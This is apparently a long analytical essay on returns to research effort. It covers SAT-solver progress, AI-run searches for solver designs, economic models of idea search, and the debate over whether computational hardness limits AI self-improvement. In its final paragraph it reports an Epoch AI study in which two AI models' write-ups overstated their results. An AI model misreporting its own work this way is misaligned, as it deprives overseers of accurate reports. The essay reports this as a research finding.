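All these projects started from standard methods or drew on them. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, searched a less common kind of design. Their baseline solver treats a formula as a physical system. Its variables change continuously according to a set of equations, and the system comes to rest only when the variables encode a solution. Language models proposed and tested new equations, and proposed measures for ranking the designs. The search produced 414 designs and 42 measures.

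The number of simulation steps grew roughly as N^2.51 for the baseline solver, where N is the number of variables. The fitted curve for the leading design, number 340, was N^1.46. If both curves held, a thousandfold increase in steps would raise the solvable problem size about 16-fold with the baseline solver and about 113-fold with design 340.

But they don't hold at the largest sizes, as the medians on new formulas show.

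| Variables | Tuned baseline, steps | Design 340, steps | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 655,000 | 35,000 | 19-fold |
| 1,810 | 3,097,000 | 125,000 | 25-fold |
| 2,560 | over 25,000,000 | 655,000 | over 38-fold |

Between 1,810 and 2,560 variables, the steps for design 340 grew about fivefold, which implies an exponent of about 4.8 rather than the fitted 1.46. The new design is much faster at every size in the table, and its advantage grows with size. It is not known whether its running time follows a power law on larger formulas. Hoos's method of predicting larger sizes from smaller ones would have rejected the fitted curve.

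The formulas are also a special case because they are planted. A program picks a hidden assignment, then generates random clauses and keeps only those that the assignment satisfies. Every formula therefore has a solution, and the solver never has to prove that none exists. The way the program picks clauses can also leave statistical traces of the hidden assignment, so planted formulas can be easier than ordinary random ones of the same size. Zhang and colleagues used a generator setting meant to disguise these traces, but gains on such formulas still may not carry over to industrial formulas or unsatisfiable ones.

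Zhang and colleagues also repeated the search under different conditions, which few studies of research effort can do. For each run, they recorded the largest formula size at which its solvers could solve more than half of the formulas within a set budget. Every run started at 453 variables.

| How the search ranked designs | After 56 new designs | After 166 new designs |
|---|---|---|
| Many measures combined, with guidance from a supervising model | 905 | 1,280 |
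| Many measures combined, without that guidance | 905 | 905 |
| One measure written by an expert, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Same measure, second run | 640 | 640 |

Nearly tripling the number of designs doubled the solvable size in one run, raised it by 41% in another, and added nothing in the other two. The two runs with the expert's measure had the same set-up, but the final solvable size was four times as large in one as in the other. Luck therefore mattered at least as much as effort. We cannot tell from a single history, such as the record of SAT solvers since 1992, how much of the progress came from luck of this kind.

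The choice of measure also affected progress. Two runs that ranked designs by a poorly chosen average made no progress in about 60 designs. While SATLUTION's feedback emphasised the number of formulas solved, it improved mainly on unsatisfiable formulas. After PAR-2 scores were introduced following cycle 33, it shifted towards solving satisfiable ones faster. In both projects, people chose the overall goal and the test problems. Human researchers often have to work out what to measure, and a fixed benchmark removes that part of the job.

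### How much earlier research the AI runs inherited

The AI runs cost little, but their results depended on earlier research. SATLUTION began with code that developers had refined over decades, and it relied on a competition's formulas and existing proof checkers. Models that wrote solvers from scratch had still learned from the published literature and public code. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* acknowledges that its model may have seen existing solvers in training, so some of its output could be close to a copy.

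An invented example shows how much this affects an estimate of r. Suppose people had spent 5,000 researcher-years on SAT before 2025, and SATLUTION added the equivalent of one more. Cumulative research would have risen by 0.02%. With r at 3.54, the expected speedup would be about 0.07%, which is far too small to detect in a competition, yet SATLUTION's gain was easy to detect.

A small human team can also win a competition after a year's work on an existing solver, while thousands of other authors publish on SAT without making the best solver any faster. Either author counts greatly overstate the effort that goes into solver speed, or competition gains overstate general progress, and probably both are true to some extent. An estimate of r that uses author counts for input and competition results for output contains both errors, which may not cancel out.

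## Economic models that treat research as a search through combinations

Some economists derive the returns to research from assumptions about how researchers search, so they don't have to count authors. In the simplest version, each idea is a random draw from a distribution of quality. People use only the best idea found so far, so progress is the rise in quality of the best of K draws as K grows. Its speed depends on how common very good ideas are and how many resources it takes to test an idea.

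### The best of K draws

Suppose researchers draw ideas independently from a distribution that never changes. The latest of K ideas is the best so far with probability 1/K, since each of the K is equally likely to be the best. The expected number of record-breaking ideas is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, or about ln K + 0.58. A thousand draws produce about 7.5 records on average, and a million produce about 14.4. The distribution affects how much each record improves on the last, but not the expected number of records.

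With an exponential tail, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is e^(−x). An idea that beats the current best does so by 1 on average, however good the current best is. The expected best therefore equals the expected number of times a draw sets a new best, which is 7.5 after a thousand draws and 14.4 after a million. Each further thousandfold increase in draws adds about 6.9, so the expected best grows logarithmically with the number of draws.

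With a Pareto tail, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−α), so very good ideas are much more common than with a thinner tail. Each new record beats the previous one by a percentage that does not shrink on average, and the best of K draws grows like K^(1/α). If α is 2, a thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the best by about 32, whether it starts from a thousand draws or a million.

Jones (2023), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proves that for almost any distribution, the best of K draws stays close to the quality that one draw in K exceeds. The table shows the typical values this rule gives for five distributions, which are slightly lower than the averages above.

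| Distribution of quality | Best grows like | After 1,000 draws | After 1,000,000 draws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz (used for human lifespans) | ln ln K | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Normal | √(ln K) | 3.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Exponential | ln K | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 |
| Lognormal | e^√(2 ln K) | 22 | 116 | 5.3 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | √K | 32 | 1,000 | 32 |

The returns to research depend as much on how quality is measured as on its distribution. If the logarithm of quality has an exponential tail, quality itself has a Pareto tail. The same research can therefore have logarithmic returns by one measure and much better returns by another, as happens with the size of problem a solver can handle and the solver's speed.

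### Kortum's constant cost per idea

Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tries to explain why productivity growth and patenting in the United States stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment grew sixfold. He assumes that each researcher has ideas at a constant rate, but that an idea earns a patent only if it is better than every earlier idea for the same product. Because the Kth idea does so with probability 1/K, a steady flow of patents requires ever more researchers.

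Productivity then grows steadily only if each patent is, on average, the same percentage improvement. In an earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), Kortum proves that only a Pareto tail has this property. With an exponential tail, an exponentially growing number of researchers would raise quality by only a fixed amount each year, and the growth rate would fall towards zero.

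However, the Pareto tail that fits economic data is thin. Kortum reports that estimates of 1/α are generally below 0.1. At α = 10, a thousandfold increase in draws doubles the best draw, which is almost what the exponential tail gives between a thousand and a million draws. The difference becomes clear only from a million to a billion draws, where the best draw doubles again with the Pareto tail but rises by 48% with the exponential one. The two tails are therefore hard to distinguish using data that cover a limited range of research effort.

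In this model, the returns parameter r equals 1/α. The r of 3.54 estimated for SAT solvers would require α to be about 0.28, a tail so heavy that the mean quality of ideas is infinite. The model's assumption that developers make independent draws from a fixed distribution is therefore probably wrong for solvers, since developers start from the last good solver.

### When combinations outnumber tests

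Kortum's model doesn't explain where ideas come from. In *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), new ideas come from combining old ones, much as a plant-breeding station crosses existing varieties to get new ones. A station with 100 varieties can make 4,950 different crosses. If 1% of crosses are useful, testing them all yields about 50 new varieties, and the resulting 150 varieties allow 11,175 crosses. But a station that can run only 500 tests a year gains about five varieties annually, however many crosses are possible.

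Weitzman concludes that growth is limited mainly by the ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, and much less by the supply of potential ideas. Testing uses resources, so the growing number of combinations does not by itself speed up progress.

Jones reaches a more optimistic result with a different assumption about testing. In his model, N ingredients can form 2^N recipes, since each recipe either includes or omits each ingredient. The quality of each recipe is an independent draw from a thin-tailed distribution. If the tail is exponential, the quality of the best recipe grows in proportion to ln 2^N, and therefore to N. With ten ingredients there are 1,024 recipes, and the best has an expected quality of 7.5. With twenty there are about a million, and the expected quality of the best is 14.4. Doubling the ingredients roughly doubles the best quality, so if the number of ingredients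 grows exponentially, productivity does too.

This result depends on the tail of the distribution. If the distribution is normal, productivity grows at half the growth rate of the number of ingredients. If it is lognormal, productivity's growth rate rises without limit, and if it is Gompertz, productivity grows only linearly.

The result also depends on the effort needed to test each recipe becoming extremely small. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher evaluates a fixed number of new ingredients per period, along with every recipe they make possible. The eleventh ingredient adds 1,024 recipes and the twenty-first adds about a million, but both take the same effort to evaluate. If every recipe took the same effort to test, as in Kortum's model, returns would be logarithmic again.

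Jones defends the assumption by arguing that researchers can dismiss most recipes at a glance. He recounts that the economist George Akerlof compared most combinations to "chicken ice cream". He also points out that chess grandmasters find good moves among vast numbers of possible lines of play. In his model, the number of ideas that beat the current best stays constant per researcher, so researchers would need to spend much time only on those ideas.

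That defence works where bad combinations are easy to recognise. In a market split problem with 70 retailers, nearly all of the 2^70 combinations are wrong, but Gurobi cannot rule out enough of them to finish.

Jones also treats recipes that share nearly all their ingredients as unrelated draws. He expects the result to hold if the similarity between recipes fades quickly as they share fewer ingredients, but he leaves that case to later work.

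### What patents and publications show

Kortum's model predicts that a constant number of valuable new ideas per year sustains growth, because with a Pareto tail each one is a large improvement. In Jones's model the tail is thin and improvements are small, so the number must rise exponentially.

US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's model. In 2019 they received 186,000, or 390,000 with foreign inventors included. Kortum leaves out foreign patents because most of them result from research done elsewhere. Jones includes them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they originated.

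Changes in patent law may explain part of the rise in patents, so Jones also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents. Kelly and colleagues classed a patent as a breakthrough if its text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. The number of breakthrough patents per year rose about fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and about eightfold between 1980 and 2002. The number of academic publications has grown by 3.3 to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

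Jones concludes that the evidence favours thin tails, and the long-run rise in breakthrough patents supports this. But the number of breakthrough patents was fairly stable from 1950 to 1980, as Kortum's model predicts. It then jumped eightfold without a comparable jump in economic growth, which is hard to reconcile with either model.

The idea that inventions are combinations has better support. Jones cites work by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that half of US patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in a new way, and that more than three quarters have done so in recent decades. None of these figures measures the cost of testing a combination, and Jones's result differs from Weitzman's because of what each assumes about that cost.

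### Rugged landscapes

*Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape*, by Kauffman, Lobo and Macready, models a firm that starts from the recipe it already uses. A recipe has N operations, each with S possible settings, so there are S^N recipes. They form a landscape in which neighbouring recipes differ in one setting and height represents efficiency. The firm tests a recipe that differs from its own in d operations, pays a cost proportional to d, and switches if the new recipe is better.

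If the operations do not affect one another, the landscape has a single peak. A firm with 100 operations and two settings for each can find the best of 2^100 recipes in 100 tests, by trying the other setting of each operation once. If every operation affects every other, changing one setting changes the efficiency of them all. The landscape is then rugged, and a recipe is no closer in efficiency to its neighbours than to any other recipe. Starting from a good recipe therefore no longer helps, and the search again amounts to independent draws.

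*Method for optimal search on a technology landscape* (2001), a patent application based on the same work, describes simulations with 100 operations. A firm that starts with an average recipe and tests six recipes at any given distance does best by changing about 50 operations when the operations interact little, but only about five when they interact more. A firm whose recipe is already very good always does best by making small changes, because distant recipes are likely to be average. Returns diminish as the recipe improves, even though the draws are not independent.

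Kauffman and colleagues cite studies which found that firms mostly search close to their existing technology. That fits the model, but firms might also search this way because they are cautious or know little about the alternatives.

### How interdependent parts slow improvement

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models how interactions between a technology's parts affect its rate of progress. A technology has n parts, each with its own cost, and changing any part alters the costs of d parts, including its own. In each attempt, an inventor picks a part at random, draws new costs for all d affected parts, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls. Every attempt counts the same, however many parts it affects.

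If new costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that d of them add up to less than a small total C is proportional to C^d. A successful attempt lowers the cost by an amount proportional to C, so the average reduction per attempt is proportional to C^(d+1). After many attempts, the cost therefore falls as t^(−1/d), where t is the number of attempts. More generally, it falls as t^(−1/(γd)), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part.

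With γ = 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if the parts are independent, eight times as many if each change affects three parts, and 1,024 times as many if each change affects ten. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run exponent.

Measured by output per unit of cost, these attempts are draws from a Pareto tail with exponent γd. This may explain the tail that Kortum had to assume. With γ = 1, his thin tail with α = 10 would correspond to a design in which each change affects ten parts.

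Some parts of a real design are more interconnected than others. The parts that are hardest to improve eventually make up most of the cost, and if there is only one such part, the cost stays flat for long periods and then drops suddenly.

McNerney and colleagues note that costs in many industries fall by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, which matches γd = 3. But production is a rough proxy for attempts, and γ is hard to measure separately. The inventor in the model also learns nothing from failed attempts, and McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better.

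*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) models invention as the recombination of existing ideas. In the model, recombination across all of science and technology produces exponential improvement, and interactions between a technology's components help explain why the rate varies from 3% to 65% a year between technologies.

*Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (2017) tested the role of interactions by counting how often six words that tend to signal conflicts between parts appeared in patents for 27 technologies. Technologies with lower counts tended to improve faster, as the model predicts. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. The word count is an indirect measure, and other differences between technologies could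 produce the same pattern, but this is still the most direct test of any of these models.

### Predicting which combinations will work

McNerney's inventor picks at random, while a researcher with a good theory or an AI model does not. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, represent this with a parameter θ between 0 and 1. A researcher who can draw on m ideas has Z = 2^m possible combinations, and discoveries are proportional to

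(Z^θ − 1)/θ.

As θ approaches zero, the expression becomes ln Z, which is proportional to m, so doubling m from 20 to 40 doubles the number of discoveries. With θ = 0.1, the same change raises the expression fivefold, from 30 to 150. θ reflects how much of the space researchers can search effectively, and the model has no explicit cost per test.

If θ stayed above zero forever, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ returns to zero because the growing number of combinations overwhelms any search technology. Under this assumption, AI that raises θ speeds up growth only temporarily. They assume this partly because unlimited acceleration would break the growth model, and they offer no measurements of θ.

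Their later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl), includes an explicit cost of testing. A predictive model ranks combinations, and researchers test them in that order. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate molecules work. Testing in random order takes 91 tests on average to find one. If a model places five of the ten among its top 50, the average falls to 8.5.

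The same three economists conclude in *Superhuman Science* that better prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing. Suppose each test of a molecule costs $1,000. If a working molecule is worth $500,000, a company would search even without the ranking, so the ranking cuts the average number of tests from 91 to 8.5. If a working molecule is worth $50,000, a random search would cost more than it returns, so the company would test only if it had the ranking.

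A better ranking is less powerful than a better branching rule in a solver, because the ranking only changes the order of the tests and each failure still rules out one candidate. Finding all ten working molecules would take about 843 tests on average with the ranking and 910 without it, and showing that no molecule works would take all 1,000 either way. A good branching rule makes the remaining subproblems smaller at every split, so the reductions multiply, including when the solver has to prove that no solution exists.

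If each new ingredient doubles the number of candidates, an 11-fold saving in tests offsets the growth from only three or four more ingredients. Prediction has a larger effect if its accuracy improves as the space grows, or if it can reject partial designs and so rule out every candidate that contains them.

### Applications to AI-run research

In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) divides research into choosing questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing them. He argues that AI currently helps most with designs. In drug development, the bottleneck then moves to clinical trials, which take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion per drug. In software, AI can also run the tests, so it can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times without waiting for a physical experiment. Solver development is close to this case, although running the solvers made up most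 of SATLUTION's cost.

Oettl models research productivity as the product of productivity at each of the four stages. That formula does not capture the bottleneck he describes, since a tenfold gain in design would always raise output tenfold, even if trials had no room for more drugs. A model in which the slowest stage limits output would fit his examples better.

AI may also change which combinations researchers try. Oettl cites a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues of 41 million natural-science papers, which found that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers, but that the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. They may have published more because more productive scientists adopt AI sooner. But if AI use does narrow the range of topics, counting papers as independent draws overstates how much of the space of combinations they explore.

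*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) adds incentives. In its model, AI gives firms easier access to distant fields, which favours radical combinations. But AI also helps competitors replace each innovation sooner, which reduces the reward for making one.

These studies treat AI mainly as a tool for human researchers and firms. The search through solver designs by Zhang and colleagues is closer to AI-run research, and it allows a small test of whether designs behave like independent draws. If they were independent draws from any fixed distribution of quality, the best of the 166 designs would have a 34% chance (56/166) of being among the first 56. In two of the four runs, the solvable size did not grow after the first 56 designs. That is compatible with independent draws, but four runs are too few to show much, and small improvements may not have changed the recorded size.

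### Which assumptions give logarithmic returns

The table shows how results grow with cumulative research effort E, if researchers do not duplicate one another's work.

| Cost of testing | Other assumptions | Results grow like |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every idea | Independent draws, exponential tail | ln E |
| Same for every idea | Independent draws, Pareto tail (Kortum) | E^(1/α) |
| Same for every combination | Constant share of combinations useful (Weitzman's limit on testing) | E, counted in new ideas |
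| Same for every ingredient, with all its recipes | Independent draws, exponential tail (Jones) | E |
| Same for every attempt | Blind changes to d linked parts (McNerney) | E^(1/(γd)), measured as output per unit of cost |

Returns are therefore logarithmic only if the tail is exponential, the cost per test does not fall, and tests give no information about other combinations. With a normal or Gompertz tail, returns are even lower. With a Pareto tail, returns are better than logarithmic, but doubling the results still takes about a thousand times the effort when α = 10. If the parts do not interact, the number of tests needed to find the best design grows only in proportion to the number of parts.

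## The argument that hard search problems limit research, and the replies

Critics of forecasts of runaway AI progress often argue that research is a hard search problem, so even much faster or smarter researchers would discover only a little more. Their usual target is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good predicted in 1965. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The argument against him has four steps:

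1. Research is a search through combinations of ideas, designs or steps in a proof.
2. The time such a search takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem.
3. Large gains in computing power or intelligence therefore bring only small gains in discovery.
4. AI that improves AI will therefore slow down.

Solvers give the argument some support, because even a thousandfold speedup adds only a fixed number of variables to the hard random formulas that the SAT solver kcnfs can solve. But the argument holds only if research scales as kcnfs does and problem size is the right measure of research output.

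### Who makes the argument

Few writers defend all four steps together. Yudkowsky (2013) gives one of the clearest statements of the argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but rejects it. He calls the predicted outcome an "intelligence fizzle". The argument is that most search spaces are exponentially large, so an AI that puts work w into improving itself gets a return of log w. Reinvesting that return raises the next one only to log(w + log w). If w is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 (in natural logarithms), the second is 6.915, and later ones hardly change.

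In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh writes that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". He concedes that complexity theory is largely about worst cases and that AI relies on heuristics, but he expects the heuristics to have limits too. He doubts only the runaway growth of AI, which in 2016 he expected to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

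The novelist Ramez Naam uses chemistry as his example in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s, yet exact simulation of anything with more than a few electrons is still impractical. Pebblebed's 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* presents the argument as reassurance about AI. It describes all computation as "boxed in on all sides by hard problems", however intelligent the machine.

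The 2015 survey *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity* makes the strongest form of the argument. It contends that if P ≠ NP, people will only ever solve some problems approximately, and better solutions will come from "additional hardware resources not higher intelligence". The history of MIP solvers contradicts this, since newer algorithms solved many instances that older ones could not solve on the same machine. P ≠ NP would rule out an algorithm that is fast on every instance, but algorithms could still improve a great deal on the instances people actually have.

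### Whether research problems are that hard

Exponential hardness usually refers to finding exact answers to the worst instances of a problem. Gwern Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that people and machines can often manage with approximate answers or solutions to easier instances. Exact methods have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

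A delivery company loses almost nothing by accepting such a tour, but approximation doesn't always help. A proof that is 99.95% correct is still invalid, and some problems are hard even to approximate. In 3-SAT formulas with exactly three variables per clause, random guessing satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger share is NP-hard, even when the formula has a solution.

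A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI* considers complexity a decent guide to difficulty despite many exceptions, especially the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer. That standard is fairer, but it is hard to apply to research because nobody has defined an average instance of the problem "find a better way to train a language model".

Gwern also points out that people can change the problem to an easier one. Warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that their robots don't need to see as well as people do. Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, became far more tractable in a similar way, because the program AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins from patterns in known ones, without simulating the physics. This approach works only if the easier problem serves the same purpose, so it helps less when someone needs to prove a particular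 theorem.

Gwern also replies that constant factors matter. Better hardware and careful programming can make one agent several orders of magnitude faster than another, which he thinks is enough to multiply the size of problem it can solve. This is true when difficulty grows as a power of problem size, but the critics are right about problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, where a given speedup only adds a fixed amount to the solvable size.

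One weakness in comparing Pebblebed's box to cryptography is that cryptographers deliberately pick problems that seem hard in nearly every instance, and nothing suggests that research problems are selected that way. Attackers can also get past encryption without solving the mathematical problem behind it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency steals keys, tampers with hardware and exploits software bugs.

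### How the unit of output changes the verdict

Even if research problems are exponentially hard, the same gain can look small in one unit and very large in another. The table shows what a thousandfold speedup would do for kcnfs. It uses median times that Mu and Hoos measured, but the benchmark and customer are invented.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Largest formula solved in about 65 minutes | 550 variables | 762 variables |
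| Time to solve a formula with 550 variables | 65 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Share of a benchmark solved, with sizes spread evenly from 500 to 800 variables | 17% | 87% |
| Value to a customer whose formula has 700 variables | none | full |

Returns are logarithmic by the first measure. By the last measure, they are zero until the solver reaches 700 variables, then jump to their full value and rise no further.

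Chess raises the same difficulty. A 2018 blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy observes that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and algorithms improved exponentially. The post argues that if designing machines is like playing chess, there will be no intelligence explosion.

But the Elo rating used in chess is a logarithmic scale by definition. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by about 1.8. At around 50 points a year, the rate in Grace's chess data, a program's odds against a fixed opponent grow by a third every year, so even odds become 100,000 to one after 40 years. Linear progress in rating is therefore exponential progress in odds. Walsh himself makes the general point that exponential growth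 in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale.

Gwern argues that small advantages often have large consequences. In 2016 the best chess program had a rating of about 3358, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen had peaked at about 2882. The gap gives the program an expected score of 94% in one game. If no games were drawn, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. Similarly, if a shipping company has costs of $100 million and a profit of $3 million, cutting costs by 1% raises its profit by a third.

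However, these examples all involve rivals, and a small gain in discovery can produce a large advantage over a rival. A company that finds every new drug a week before its competitors might take the whole market, even though patients would get each drug only a week sooner. Gwern's examples are therefore better evidence for his main claim, that AI could have very large effects on the world, than for the idea that AI would make discoveries much faster.

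### Whether self-improvement would slow down

In the last step of the argument, a better AI designs its own successor. Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of how intelligent it is. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one 40% more intelligent than itself. That AI could manage a further 19%, and the gains would keep shrinking, levelling off at twice the first AI's intelligence. In an earlier version that Gwern quotes, the new AI would be only 70% as intelligent as its designer. Gwern objects that a program could do better by copying itself.

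Naam's figures are successive square roots of 2. They fit a model in which each AI designs its successor from scratch in a fixed time. If each AI can build on earlier work instead, the ceiling disappears. Suppose reaching intelligence level N takes N² units of work in total, and an AI at level N does N units a year. Going from level 10 to 11 takes 21 units and going from 100 to 101 takes 201, which is about two years of work in each case, so growth slows in percentage terms but never stops.

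Whether self-improvement stalls under logarithmic returns also depends on a model's other assumptions. In Yudkowsky's example, it stops almost at once because the AI makes a single investment, w, and then adds only the small returns to it. The Princeton post assumes that the AI keeps working and that its rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Its intelligence at time T then grows like T log T, slightly faster than linearly.

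The 2015 survey cites another logarithmic limit, which Mahoney proved for programs that rewrite themselves. The complexity of the nth version (the length of its shortest description) can exceed the original's by only about log n. This is because anyone with the original could recreate the nth version by running it and counting to n, and writing down n takes about log n digits. But description length is a poor measure of ability. The idea of learning a clause from each conflict greatly improved SAT solvers, though it takes only a few lines to describe.

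The returns parameter r gives a clearer dividing line. Suppose AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the amount of research it does, and researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Growth then accelerates when r is above 1, stays exponential when r equals 1, and slows in percentage terms when r is below 1. Naam's square law corresponds to an r of 0.5.

For solvers, the estimates of r were above 1 when output was measured by speed, but the equivalent figure for the size of problem they could solve was far below 1. Which measure is right for AI depends on what limits AI research. Speed is the right measure if the research needs more researchers like the present ones, because more efficient software supplies them. Problem size is closer to the right measure if the research needs researchers who can solve problems that no number of the present ones could.

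Yudkowsky expects large returns but doubts that any single law covers every case, and he cites evidence on both sides. Exponentially more computing gives a chess program only linear gains in search depth. But Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,202 with about a fifth of the processing speed he gives for Deep Blue, which was rated around 2,700. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the power of its chips grew faster. He suspects that in many sciences, exponentially growing investment has produced roughly constant annual progress.

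He gives most weight to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. He argues that the fossil record would look different if each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more selection or much larger brains.

*Computation complexity of AGI design* objects that this evidence suffers from a selection effect. People can ask the question only on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. The selection effect can even hide differences in difficulty between steps. Suppose evolution needs two lucky steps, which take 100 billion and one trillion years on average. On the rare planets where both happen within 5 billion years, each takes about 1.7 billion years on average, so the two look equally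 hard.

That calculation does not explain the hominid record. Steps that hard would typically be more than a billion years apart, while the ones Yudkowsky compares took a few million years at most. The objection is stronger if the difficult part of intelligence evolved long before the hominids, and *Computation complexity of AGI design* suggests that human intelligence combines an easy component with a harder one.

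Naam also argues that companies are already superhuman intelligences that improve themselves. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet the time between doublings of computing speed has stayed roughly constant. Yudkowsky replies that the engineers' brains did not get any faster. If the engineers ran on the chips they designed, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5, and computing speed would become infinite after 36 months. He does not believe that figure, but he thinks the direction is right. He also expects an AI to improve its algorithms and rent more computers long before it needs new chip factories, which take years to build.

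### Hanson on why algorithms keep pace with hardware

An AI that improves its own algorithms may still be limited by the computing power it needs to test them. The economist Robin Hanson's *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* starts from a draft of Grace's report, in which hardware and algorithms improved at similar rates, well within a factor of two. Hanson found this odd, because large companies develop chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups invent algorithms. His preferred explanation is that decent ideas for algorithms are always plentiful but hard to explore on limited hardware. As machines get faster, programmers can try more ideas, and some beat the previous best.

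If Hanson is right, self-improving algorithms are less likely to make huge gains, because an AI would need ever more hardware to find each new improvement. He reaches much the same conclusion as the critics without assuming that research is exponentially hard. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) also concludes that an AI cannot cause an explosion by changing its algorithms, and that the rising cost of hardware and data would limit other kinds of self-improvement.

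The history of solvers only partly fits Hanson's explanation. Running solvers made up most of SATLUTION's cost, as he would expect. But much of CPLEX's speedup in 1998 came from ideas that theorists had published long before, and hardware made no comparable jump that year.

Hanson later added that programmers may already know better algorithms that help only on larger machines. This cannot explain most of the progress in SAT, because in the time-leap experiment the new solvers far outperformed the old ones even on the old machine.

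He also predicted that sequential algorithms, which run on one processor, would improve more slowly because single processors had stopped getting much faster. But the tests of past competition winners on the same cluster showed that sequential SAT solvers kept improving. This doesn't clearly refute his prediction, because developers can test a sequential solver on hundreds of formulas at once, so more processors still let them run more experiments.

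Algorithmic and hardware progress may also have matched partly because of which fields Grace happened to study. Sherry and Thompson's textbook survey found enormous differences in how much algorithm families had improved, and about half had barely improved. This makes a theory of why algorithms keep pace with hardware less useful.

### How research differs from solving a formula

Researchers can often switch to an easier question, whereas a solver must answer the one it is given. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, points out that an AI could be superintelligent without solving impossible problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Researchers can also publish partial answers and reuse results in other fields. A commenter on Grace's summary recalls that specialists in AI planning once got roughly tenfold speedups by translating their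 problems into SAT.

Researchers often need only one success. A chemist who finds a working drug does not have to prove that no better one exists. In this respect, research is more like finding a solution to a satisfiable formula than proving that a formula has none. On satisfiable random formulas, WalkSAT's running time grows only as a power of the problem size.

Researchers can also change how they describe a problem. *The Existential Theory of Research* (2026) models discovery as depending on a simple representation, enough observations and a feasible computation. It argues that discovery is hard because at least one of these must fail, and that progress can come from finding a representation that exposes hidden structure. For example, the pigeonhole problem is hard as a set of clauses but easy as a set of inequalities. But finding such a representation is part of the research and may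 be as hard as the original search.

Research is also harder than solving in other ways. A solver can check a proposed solution to a formula almost instantly, while a drug trial takes years. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists the difficulty of evaluation among the limits that critics of self-improvement emphasise. Researchers also have to decide what counts as success, whereas a formula states its conditions exactly. Many failed experiments reveal little about other designs, while each conflict in a CDCL solver yields a clause that can rule out a vast number of combinations.

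Another objection is that tuning solvers is not much like AI research. Hundreds of specialists have spent decades refining a few methods for SAT and MIP, while some of the largest advances in AI came from fairly simple new designs, such as the transformer architecture behind most language models. This is a good reason not to apply a solver's rate of progress directly to AI. But solver research also had simple breakthroughs, such as Chaff's improvements to clause learning. Solvers may therefore show what happens once simple breakthroughs become rare. AI could reach that stage later, and nobody knows how much it would have improved by then.

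### AI-run research in 2026

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research to test some of these claims directly. In September, a group of AI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that the proof took 88 hours, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents took part, using an OpenAI model that was not available to the public. That comes to about 100 years of agent time on one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

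The Navier–Stokes problem has a reliable test of success, which most research lacks. Scientific American notes that OpenAI had the proof certified in the programming language Lean, which almost guarantees that it is correct.

AI systems did much worse on a question in AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (October 2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

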